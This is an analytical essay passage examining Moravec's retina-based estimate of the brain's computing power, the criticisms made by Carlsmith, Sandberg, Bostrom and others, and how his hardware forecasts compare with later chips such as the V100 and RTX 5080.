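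Neuroscientists who spoke to Carlsmith did not settle on one basis for scaling up from the retina. According to Open Philanthropy's interview notes, Baccus answered "maybe" when asked whether neurons in the cortex need about as much computing to model as neurons in the retina, and thought a volume-by-volume comparison might work. Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit on how hard the brain is to simulate. But he thought the roughly right method was to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive at them, which is the mechanistic method.

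The factor also determines whether the brain estimates from the neural networks conflict with Carlsmith's mechanistic method. He treated those estimates, which run from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, as weak evidence that his mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 is too low. Both networks give estimates well above that range if the retina is scaled to the brain by synapses. If it is scaled by neurons, the salamander estimate is within the range and the primate estimate starts at its upper end. With a factor of 10,000, the salamander and primate estimates are 10^17 and 10^18.

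Models of the retina that need less computation remove the conflict. The version of the salamander network with separable filters and smaller windows needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s for a retina, and the rough count for Meister's model is 1.5 × 10^11. Multiplying these figures by 10,000 gives 8 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Both estimates are below 10^17 even with Moravec's factor of 100,000.

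## Whether the retina can stand for the rest of the brain

Every way of scaling up from the retina assumes that retinal and brain tissue do about the same amount of useful computing per cubic centimetre, per neuron or per synapse. Moravec had no direct evidence for this, because he knew of no other part of the brain whose work he could match convincingly with a program. In the peer commentary on his 1998 article, he admitted that the retina was "untypical" and said he would use another structure if he had good computer equivalents for one.

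### Optimised, repetitive and flat

Sandberg considered this a more serious problem than the choice of MIPS as a unit. He described the retina as highly optimised and "fairly stereotypal", meaning it repeats much the same circuit across its area. It also has to be flat to work, which lengthens the distances between cells, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. He concluded that any estimate of the brain based on the retina was very uncertain.

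Moravec replied that extrapolating from the retina could make his figure for the brain too high or too low. It could be too high because vision is vital to survival and the retina has to be thin and transparent, so natural selection may have packed more computing into it than into average nerve tissue. It could be too low because the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, so evolution had more ways of arranging it and may have found better ones.

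The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), found the first possibility more likely. He saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex. He expected the reverse, because edge detection is a low-level task that evolution and learning have presumably optimised more than higher thought. This is plausible, but it gives only the direction of the error, and neither he nor Moravec had a measurement of its size.

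The retina's repetitiveness reduces the computation needed to imitate it. When a program treats every point the same way, neighbouring points can share work, which is how running totals cut a 15 × 15 filter from 676 instructions per point to 16. If each point had its own set of weights, the program would have to multiply every pixel separately. The cortex is also regular in its general plan, and Bostrom points out that its layers, cells and connections look much alike across regions and even across species. But learning sets the strengths of individual connections, and a program can share work only where the strengths match. This is a good reason to think that Moravec's method understates the computation the cortex requires.

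Flatness limits how many neighbours a cell can reach. About 310 cells lie within ten cell widths of a cell in a sheet one cell thick, compared with about 4,200 in a solid block. The difference between the retina and the cortex is smaller than this, because the retina has several layers and the cortex is itself a folded sheet a few millimetres thick. The advantage Sandberg saw in a third dimension is mainly that each neuron can have more connections.

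### Four differences from the cortex

Carlsmith lists several ways the retina differs from the rest of the brain, but says that not all of them clearly imply more computation per unit in the brain. Differences in connections, feedback, plasticity and specialisation affect the estimate in different ways.

The number of connections has the most direct effect. Baccus told Carlsmith that a neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs. If the retina has a billion synapses in 0.1 cubic centimetres of circuitry, and the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 in 1,500 cubic centimetres, the brain has 7 to 70 times as many per cubic centimetre. A program that does one calculation per connection at a fixed rate would need proportionally more computation for the same volume. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Baccus thought adding connections to a model was easy but was unsure whether researchers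 could optimise the larger models in the same way.

The cells that receive these connections may also be more complex. In the pyramidal cells of the cortex, the branches near the cell body behave differently from those at the far end. Meister said that modeling each cell as two simple neurons, one for each part, captures this fairly well and doubles the computation. Baccus recalled that the neuroscientist Bartlett Mel estimated around five separately computing branches per neuron. Some retinal cells do similar processing in their branches, so the retina already does part of this extra computation.

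Signals in the retina travel almost entirely towards the optic nerve, while regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. Simulating this feedback need not add much computation. A program uses the same multiplication and addition for a backward connection as for a forward one. In the recurrent network that predicts the activity of primate ganglion cells, the connections that carry earlier activity back into the layers account for 5,000 of the 55,550 multiplications in each step, or 9%.

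Tracking precise timing could add more computation. Baccus thought that feedback between regions might cause oscillations in which differences of a millisecond matter, and models that average activity over ten milliseconds would blur those differences. If a program had to recompute everything each millisecond, it would run at 100 times Moravec's rate and do ten times as much work as the salamander network, which runs 100 steps a second. Baccus expected that modellers could find a way to track timing without simulating the cells' biophysics. One way would be to record when each pulse arrives and calculate only then.

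Carlsmith finds the difference in plasticity, a circuit's capacity to change with experience, especially salient. The retina adapts to light and to patterns, but Meister said that researchers had looked there for more sophisticated learning, such as storing images, and had not found it. Chichilnisky thought that the brain was probably a lot more plastic than the retina, but that the difference was one of degree. He expected to find plasticity only where it gives an evolutionary advantage, because it takes a lot of resources to build into a circuit and makes malfunction more likely.

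The known learning rules require little arithmetic. In Hebbian learning, for example, a connection grows stronger when the two cells it joins are active together. A program can do this with about one multiplication and one addition per connection, which is also what it needs to use the connection. Learning at every step would therefore double the work, and learning less often would add less. Baccus made the same point about neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. A cell has to make, release and detect each of them, but a program can represent 20 of them as a list of 20 numbers.

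Plasticity could increase the computing power needed to replace a circuit by ruling out shortcuts. A programmer can replace a piece of retina with a fixed filter because the circuit's job stays nearly the same. If a circuit takes on new jobs, its replacement must be able to take them on too, and a short program written for the original job will not be able to.

The retina seems to have a more fixed task than other brain regions mainly because researchers know more about what it does. Meister could state the retina's function almost unambiguously, but said that someone who records from the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, cannot tell which features of the pulses matter and which are accidental. Even the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, has more than one function. Carlsmith cites experiments in which a mouse's movements predicted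 activity in V1, and the same neurons represented both the movements and the images. In another experiment, V1's response to identical landmarks changed with where the mouse estimated it was in a virtual maze.

A region with several jobs needs a longer program and more memory. It needs more speed only if it does those jobs at the same time, as mouse V1 apparently does. But nobody can count the instructions without a list of the jobs, so this difference makes the estimate less certain but doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

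### How far retina researchers would generalise

Meister did not think the retina was particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. Open Philanthropy's notes record his view that it probably has a hundred cell types, has very intricate small-scale circuitry and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. This was part of his case for scaling up from the retina to find an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He acknowledged that neurons elsewhere might carry out complex chemical computations that retina models lack, but his practice was to start with the simplest explanation and add to it only when the evidence required.

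An upper limit for the brain must be based on a figure that covers all of the retina's work. Moravec's 10^9 leaves out the computations of the rarer ganglion cells and the fine timing of the signals. Meister was talking about simulation, so his remark applies better to models that reproduce the nerve signals. Even an estimate based on those models is an upper limit only if the extra connections in the cortex do not outweigh any greater efficiency in the retina.

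Chichilnisky, who acknowledged his bias as a retina expert, said that researchers tend to discover things in the brain 20 to 40 years after learning them about the retina. For example, he said, retina researchers recognised a couple of decades ago that different cell types perform distinct computations, while cortex specialists largely ignored cell types until much more recently. He called the retina a very reasonable null hypothesis, a default to hold until evidence contradicts it. But his hypothesis was about how much detail a model needs, and he added that the data on the retina itself were not yet available and would not be for a while.

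Baccus expected the cortex to perform many computations like the retina's, such as adjusting to changes in input, removing correlations between signals and representing a scene with few active cells. He also mentioned evidence from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, that both tissues have few cell types for input and more for output.

Recent work suggests more similarities between the retina and the cortex. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Michael Berry, who spent 20 years studying the retina, says its ability to predict what it will see next led him to hypothesise that cortical circuits also make predictions. He has begun to look for such predictions in the visual cortex of mice. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, deep neural networks are the best predictors of the retina's responses and also the most successful models of the visual cortex. *A simplified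 minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports that simple filters for V1 are easy to interpret but do not easily capture what the neurons respond to in natural scenes, a problem that retina modellers also face.

None of this settles how much computing each tissue does per cubic centimetre. Two circuits can both predict their inputs even if one needs a hundred times as many operations as the other. The similarities are better evidence that methods developed for the retina will work elsewhere in the brain, which the functional method also requires.

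### Drexler's assumption about activity

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought Moravec's method was more likely to overstate the computation the brain needs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he used Moravec's estimate to check his own comparisons between machines and brains. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s has about ten times the brain's capacity by Moravec's figure. Drexler presumed that average brain tissue is less active per unit of volume than a retina at work, and thought a reasonable adjustment would raise that ratio to more than 100, which implies that the brain performs less than 10^13 operations a second.

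The adjustment makes sense because a computer can move its processors from one job to another, while the brain cannot reassign an idle region to work done elsewhere. The computer therefore needs enough memory for all the brain's abilities but only enough speed for those in use at the time. Drexler compares this with mixture-of-experts networks, which activate only the relevant parts for each input. That design can increase a network's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation.

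Moravec gives no measurement of the difference in activity, but some evidence on energy use supports it. *Mitochondrial Dysfunction in the Aging Retina*, a review article, calls the retina the body's highest oxygen-consuming organ and ranks the metabolic rate of its inner neurons above that of other central neurons. According to *Metabolic profiling of retinal organoids reveals conserved core metabolites*, flickering light quickly raises oxygen use in isolated mouse retinas, so energy use follows activity. However, part of the retina's energy goes into sensing light and renewing the receptors, which is work a camera does for Moravec's program. Sarpeshkar's estimate for rods in the dark is also somewhat below the brain's average power per gram.

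A rough count of signals at synapses gives another comparison. If the retina has a billion synapses in 0.1 cubic centimetres, and each needs updating 100 times a second, that makes 10^12 updates per cubic centimetre per second. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses across the brain each second works out to between 7 × 10^9 and 7 × 10^11 per cubic centimetre. The retina would then handle 1.5 to 150 times as many signals per cubic centimetre as the brain, even though the brain has more synapses in the same space.

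With Moravec's ten updates a second, though, the range falls to between 0.15 and 15, so the brain could be busier than the retina. Drexler's assumption is reasonable, but the tenfold adjustment is a guess. The count also shows that the cortex's extra connections need not raise the estimate much, because most of them are inactive most of the time.

### A thousand neurons at a time

Even if retinal tissue is equivalent to the rest of the brain's tissue, the whole-brain estimate applies only to very efficient programs. It allows 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate each cell. The programs would instead have to reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. Each group would get a million instructions a second, the speed of the PDP-10 on which Moravec had once struggled to do stereo vision.

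The retina is Moravec's model for this saving, since one short filter replaces the roughly one hundred neurons behind each fibre of the optic nerve. He noted that almost all nervous systems contain assemblies of a thousand neurons, but a short program can't necessarily replace an assembly just because it is that size. The retinal filter is short because many cells contribute to one simple result. If a thousand cortical neurons produced a thousand unrelated results, each from a different set of inputs, the program would have to calculate every one.

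In that case, the estimate's margin depends on the number of connections. Suppose each of the thousand neurons has 1,000 synapses, and each synapse receives one spike a second. A program that spends one instruction on each spike then needs a million instructions a second, which is exactly Moravec's allowance. With 10,000 synapses per neuron it needs ten times as much, and with 100 instructions per spike as well it needs 1,000 times as much. Moravec may therefore have been too pessimistic about the crudest simulation of a neuron, but his figure is too low for a detailed one.

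The brain's redundancy allows larger savings in computation. According to Meister, the brain devotes a great many neurons to a single variable, presumably because one neuron would be too unreliable. If a thousand neurons represent only ten quantities, a program can calculate those ten without simulating each neuron. Bostrom also thought the brain was highly redundant, since large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

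Bostrom calculated what a program would need without such savings. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse and five bits per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he gave as 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. Much of the gap comes from the signalling rate. At one signal a second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10^15, only 25 times Moravec's figure.

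Bostrom replied to Moravec that nobody yet knew enough about the neocortex, the largest and outermost part of the human cortex, to simulate it in such an optimised way. He thought it plausible that researchers who could simulate individual neurons, and knew how the brain connects them, would learn to replace whole thousand-neuron modules with programs that need less computing power. They might even get down to Moravec's 1,000 instructions per neuron. But if they had to build a whole brain before they could work out what its modules do, they could make these replacements only after building a human-level AI. The first such machine would then need more computing power than later ones. Bostrom therefore put the requirement between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, depending on the degree of optimisation.

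This is a strong objection to any plan to build an AI by copying the brain. Two decades later, models of V1 were still far from complete. Carlsmith cites a 2019 study by Cadena and colleagues in which the best model accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variance in the activity of monkey V1 neurons. A programmer who wants to replace a thousand of those neurons with a short program therefore lacks a full description of what it should do.

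The same study also suggests a way around the objection. Its best model used features from a network trained only to classify photographs, and did slightly better than a network fitted directly to the V1 recordings, which scored 49.8%. Training on a task had produced features like those of the cortex without anyone supplying the cortex's wiring diagram. Training on tasks may therefore produce efficient programs without requiring much knowledge of the brain's modules, though a match of about 50% does not establish how much of V1's work such a network does.

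### Sufficient computation, necessary computation and learning

A computing speed is sufficient for a task if some program running at that speed can do it. Working programs prove that 10^9 instructions a second are sufficient to detect edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Nobody has comparable proof that 10^14 are sufficient for the whole brain. That figure is a prediction that efficient programs exist for the rest of the brain's work and need about as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina's. Bostrom's objection concerns a further condition, that people can find those programs.

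A computing speed is necessary for a task only if no program could do the task at a lower speed. The retina estimate can't establish this even for the retina, because a different method cuts the 5 × 5 edge filter from 76 instructions to 16. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that it is required. A calculation based on one way of detecting edges gives little support for a minimum, such as Bostrom's view that the entrance level for human-level AI was probably not below 10^14.

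Meister expected human-level AI to need less computing power than scaling up from the retina would suggest, because its designers would use methods suited to silicon. A computer does not need many neurons to overcome noisy synapses. He also argued that people overestimate how sophisticated human tasks are. Researchers have measured the output of typing, speech, piano playing and athletics at only 10 to 40 bits a second.

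However, low output is weak evidence of low computation. A chess move takes about 12 bits to write down, but a program may examine millions of positions to choose it. Meister acknowledged that some tasks, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, need a lot of computation for a short answer, but he saw no positive evidence that human tasks are like this.

In his 1998 article, Moravec noted that a universal computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task. His estimate is for a universal computer, so specialised hardware might match the same abilities with fewer resources.

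Learning requires a separate estimate. The whole-brain estimate is a speed, in operations per second, for a machine that already has its skills. Acquiring those skills takes a total number of operations, which a faster machine completes sooner. Drexler's figures for an image classifier show how different the two can be. Running the classifier at ten pictures a second takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, while training such a network takes about 10^19 operations. Training therefore uses as much computation as running the classifier for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would complete the training in less than three hours.

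Moravec expected robot makers to separate training from operation. Computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would process the training data and copy the results into every robot. If each robot ran at 10^14 instructions a second, the factory computers would run at 10^17. Each robot could then use a modest processor, because the same training would serve all of them. People cannot copy skills this way, so each brain has to do its own learning with the same tissue that it uses for seeing and thinking. A robot that had to keep learning like a person would need extra capacity for as long as it operated.

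Someone also has to find a design that can learn. Chichilnisky thought the hard part of replicating what the brain does was organising the software, not providing the hardware. Moravec assumed that engineers could find a design by trial and error, because evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and engineering had already repeated much of that progress. He did not include the computation for this search in his estimate of 10^14.

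## Checks on the estimate and its use in forecasting

Moravec checked his whole-brain estimate in two ways that do not depend on the retina, one based on computer chess and the other on the brain's memory. He also used the estimate to predict when cheap computers would match the brain, and enough time has passed to compare that prediction with the computers now on sale.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

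In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It had 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec converted this speed into his own unit. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so to keep up with Deep Blue such a computer would have to run at

2 × 10^8 × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second,

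or about 3 million MIPS. That is 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS he allowed for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Since man and machine played about equally well, he concluded that the match supported the retina calculation.

But Moravec had no measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his whole-brain estimate, so the figure cannot confirm that estimate. If the brain's computing power were 10 million MIPS, the efficiency would have to be about 1/3, and if it were 10 billion, about 1/3,000. Nobody knows enough about how a grandmaster's brain plays chess to rule out either efficiency.

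Moravec's other figures show how much such efficiencies can vary. He put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS (less than one instruction a second), an efficiency of less than one part in 10^14. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head, which takes a great many nerve signals, though a computer does it in one operation. He doubts that the brain's effort in playing board games has any simple relation to the computation a program needs, because evolution did not shape the brain for them.

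Champion-level chess requires far less than 3 million MIPS, which weakens the check. If it did require that much, the brain would need at least 3 million MIPS. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won the Copa Mercosur tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is less than 320 MIPS, or about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Chess programs have improved since then, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human player.

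Replacing 3 million MIPS with 320 lowers Kasparov's efficiency from 1/30 to about 1/300,000, even though only the chess program has changed. Chess therefore does not support 10^14 over a figure a hundred times larger or smaller.

### One byte per synapse

Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. He assumed that each of the brain's 10^14 synapses has enough distinguishable states to store about one byte, which gives the brain 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. He observed that computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations a second, and a supercomputer of 1990 had a billion of each. If the brain has the same ratio, its speed is 100 million MIPS, which matches his whole-brain estimate.

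Unlike the chess comparison, this one uses an input that Moravec did not derive from his own estimate. Sandberg, who criticised other parts of the argument, thought that one byte per synapse agreed with experience from modelling. But *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study of what it would take to copy a brain in software, cites estimates from a quarter of a bit to five bits per synapse. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the brain's memory could be anywhere from 3 × 10^12 to 6 × 10^14 bytes.

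The ratio of memory to speed is even looser. A computer with one megabyte per MIPS can run through its whole memory in about a second, which suits its users, but manufacturers sometimes depart far from that ratio. In Moravec's own example, the first Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, or a quarter of a megabyte per MIPS. The last half-MIPS model in the line had four megabytes, or eight megabytes per MIPS, and he called it intolerably slow. Audio processors and aircraft controllers have many MIPS for each megabyte, while a time-lapse security camera has many megabytes for each MIPS.

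Moravec accepted that computers have this ratio because their makers fit them to human time scales. Applying the ratio to the brain amounts to assuming about one operation per synapse per second. This assumption is the least demanding version of the mechanistic method, and it needs its own evidence about how often synapses are active and what each signal contributes. The agreement shows that Moravec's estimate is compatible with a simple count of synapses and signals, but not that the count is right.

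Chips built for AI have far less memory than Moravec's ratio of one byte for each operation per second would predict. By Carlsmith's figures, Nvidia's V100 data-centre chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s and has 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory, or 0.0003 bytes for each operation per second. Holding one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If Moravec had used the V100's ratio, his check would have given a figure thousands of times higher than his estimate.

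The comparison also mixes two methods, since Moravec estimated speed from what a piece of the brain accomplishes but memory from the number of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom list a memory estimate that is closer to his method for speed, made by the psychologist Thomas Landauer in 1986. Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that people learn about two bits a second while awake, or 1.5 × 10^9 bits over a lifetime. That is about 190 megabytes, which at one megabyte per MIPS would correspond to a brain of only 190 MIPS. His experiments probably miss much of what the brain stores, such as physical skills. Still, the two memory figures differ by a factor of more than 500,000, so the agreement depends heavily on counting synapses.

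A brain-like machine also needs enough memory. Bostrom expected a simulation of individual neurons to run short of speed before memory. He calculated that, with programs as efficient as Moravec's, the need for memory might exceed the need for speed by a factor of ten, unless the same shortcuts also saved memory. He therefore treated speed as the critical quantity, as Moravec did.

### From a speed to a date

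Moravec's forecasts changed with his estimate of the brain and with the money he expected society to spend. Moravec listed them himself in 2004.

| When he made it | Operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
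| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

Nobody attempted the 1974 project. The forecast from the late 1970s was accurate about hardware. Bostrom puts the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. But the machine's owners did not use it for AI, and by then Moravec no longer thought 10^12 was enough.

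In 1998 Moravec based his forecast on a computer priced at $1,000 because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. The largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that much on imitating one person when people were plentiful.

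Moravec arrived at his date of "before 2030" by extending a trend. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs typically ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, and reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 doublings. Those doublings would be complete by 2016 at one a year, by 2024 at one every 18 months, and by 2033 at one every two years. The forecast would therefore still hold if progress slowed to the 1980s rate, but not if it slowed to the post-war rate.

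### Is speed what AI lacks?

The forecast date matters for AI only if faster computers bring better AI. Robin Hanson, later known as an economist, challenged this assumption in the peer commentary on Moravec's 1998 article. Moravec had blamed the slow progress of 1960 to 1990 on computers that stayed at 1 MIPS. Hanson argued that if Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer, the field could have advanced faster by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If Moravec meant the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Hanson argued, he needed to show how fast it was.

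Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. Moving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have given those laboratories a hundred times the computing power, a lead of about seven years, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic, concentrating the equipment would have sped up progress even with that cut.

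Moravec then made a small model with 1,000 researchers who have 100 MIPS each. In the model, computing costs halve every year and human-level AI requires 10^8 MIPS, which each researcher's machine reaches in year 20. If the funders dismiss all but ten researchers and give each a hundred times the computing power, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck. Hanson answered that the model needed to specify how many trials AI would take and how quickly a given number of people and machines could do them. He added that if extra researchers were always as productive as the first ones, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

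Moravec's model forecasts the year in which hardware reaches a threshold, but he also treated the number of discoveries as a limit, and he had no estimate of it.

Hanson also questioned whether progress on problems limited by knowledge would follow the speed of computers. Moravec's examples of progress came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and takes trillions of operations a second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computers,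 but maintained that computing power determined the rate of progress under current conditions. He hoped a commercial robot industry would gather the necessary data.

Later developments favour Moravec on this point, though not in the way he expected. Language models get most of their knowledge from training on huge amounts of text. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. Acquiring knowledge has therefore become a task limited by computing power. But it also needs data, and for language models most of this came from text that people had already written, not from robots.

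Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, was surprised that Moravec emphasized speed so much. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but the project had achieved little. Duch said that speed and the right structure were both necessary. Finding that structure was relatively simple for chess, harder for the board game Go and harder still for everyday thinking. Simulating the brain did not avoid the problem, because researchers could simulate either a few neurons well or many neurons too crudely to do what real ones do.

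Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while the computers used in AI research had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. He added that robots that couldn't reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country in the 1990s, after their computers had become faster. This is a good argument that too little computing power can hold AI back, but Duch had already granted that speed was necessary, and the comparison with a mouse doesn't show that it is sufficient.

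Duch's example of Go later illustrated both positions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves, a structure that the chess programs of the 1990s lacked. AlphaGo also took a great deal of computing. Carlsmith notes that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on about five million games against itself.

### How later authors used the number

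In 1998 Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008. Moravec's figure was the lower end of Bostrom's own range, and he expected supercomputers to reach the upper end, 10^17, between 2015 and 2024. He also made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods in about fifteen years. In a 2005 postscript he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

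Blue Gene/L was not a fair test of Moravec's 1998 forecast, because by the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting anyone to devote a supercomputer to AI. In the peer commentary, David Villa suggested spending $20 million or more on a computer for AI, if only to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec thought the computer would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed the investment would pay off. He preferred to wait for cheap computers around 2020.

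In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed 10^16 calculations a second for the brain, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing by about 2020, and thought the software would take roughly a decade longer. He also made an estimate like Moravec's, but based on hearing. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil assumed that software for locating sounds needs 10^11 calculations a second and that the brain uses 0.1% of its capacity for the same job, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. Bostrom cited an estimate based on the early stages of hearing as agreeing with Moravec's.

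That agreement is better evidence than the chess match, because hearing, like vision, is something the brain evolved to do. Its weak point is the 0.1% figure, since a program rarely does exactly the job of one piece of brain and it can be unclear what fraction it replaces. Carlsmith, discussing similar estimates based on the visual cortex, asks "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Moravec's retina calculation has less of this problem, because the retina is a separate piece of tissue with a known output, the optic nerve.

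By the late 2000s the estimate was being used as a unit of computing power. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a post quoting a 2007 book on the future of AI, measures computers in "human equivalent processing power". It defines a "Kurzweil HEPP" as 10^16 operations a second and a "Moravec HEPP" as 10^13.5, halfway in powers of ten between Moravec's 1988 and 1998 figures, on the grounds that the brain does not run at full capacity most of the time. The book had predicted a $1,000 machine with the power of one Moravec HEPP for around 2020. Two years later its author noted that graphics cards costing about $500 already did about two trillion floating-point operations a second. Sixteen of them, costing $8,000, would provide one Moravec HEPP.

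Sandberg and Bostrom give the estimate a smaller role, listing it among more than a dozen others and classing it with models of whole populations of neurons. Their own calculation for such a model assumes 10^13 connections, with one operation per connection at each step and 100 steps a second, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Modelling every neuron and synapse raises this to 10^18, and modelling the electrical behaviour along each neuron's branches raises it to 10^22. Unlike Moravec, they were asking how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain. An emulation copies the brain's parts and connections without anyone having to understand what each region does, so it cannot use the shortcuts that such understanding makes possible.

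AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes estimates of the brain's computing power in *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The group reports that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible levels for emulation. It gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28 for all published estimates, but says some do not look credible even at first sight. Moravec's figure is near the bottom of this range, as one would expect from a method that counts only useful output.

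Carlsmith, who considered the estimate most carefully, scaled up from Moravec's retina figure in various ways and got 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the brain. He thought the retina figure might be a useful rough estimate for some central operations. But he gave the functional method less weight than the mechanistic method, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The mechanistic method avoids the second problem by counting synapses and spikes across the whole brain. Several experts he consulted also found its range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, though he warned that his choice of experts probably favoured lower numbers.

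Carlsmith concluded overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. Moravec's 10^14 is well within this range of uncertainty. Carlsmith also suggested improving the estimate by including more of the retina's computations, while still estimating the computation needed for the retina's tasks rather than for reproducing its exact nerve signals.

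### What $1,000 buys

In the mid-1980s, Moravec forecast that $10,000 would buy 10^13 operations a second, and this had come true by 2020. Carlsmith gives the V100 chip's price then as about $10,000 and its speed as 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the forecast. The V100 reaches that speed when it multiplies grids of 16-bit numbers, which is most of the work in running a neural network. With 32-bit numbers, its speed is about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which still meets the forecast.

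The 1998 forecast has also come true, at least for some kinds of work. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999. These are its rated maximum speeds.

| Precision | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit, for grids of numbers | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit, for grids of numbers | 9 × 10^14 |

At 16-bit precision, the card slightly exceeds Moravec's figure. Shops have often charged more than the list price, and the rest of the computer costs roughly as much as the card. But American consumer prices have about doubled since 1998, so a complete machine for $2,000 is close to what he meant by a $1,000 computer. Such a machine arrived about five years before his deadline. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic, since 10^16 is about 90 times the card's speed at 16 bits and 11 times its speed at 4 bits.

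Moravec, however, measured computing power in MIPS and rated computers by their speed on ordinary programs. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing three instructions per cycle at five billion cycles a second, runs at 240,000 MIPS, about 1/400 of his figure for the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's data give a later date on this measure. In 2007 a dollar bought about 1 MIPS, and the amount was growing tenfold every 5.6 years. Moravec's machine needs 100,000 MIPS per dollar, which at that rate would take five tenfold increases, or until 2035.

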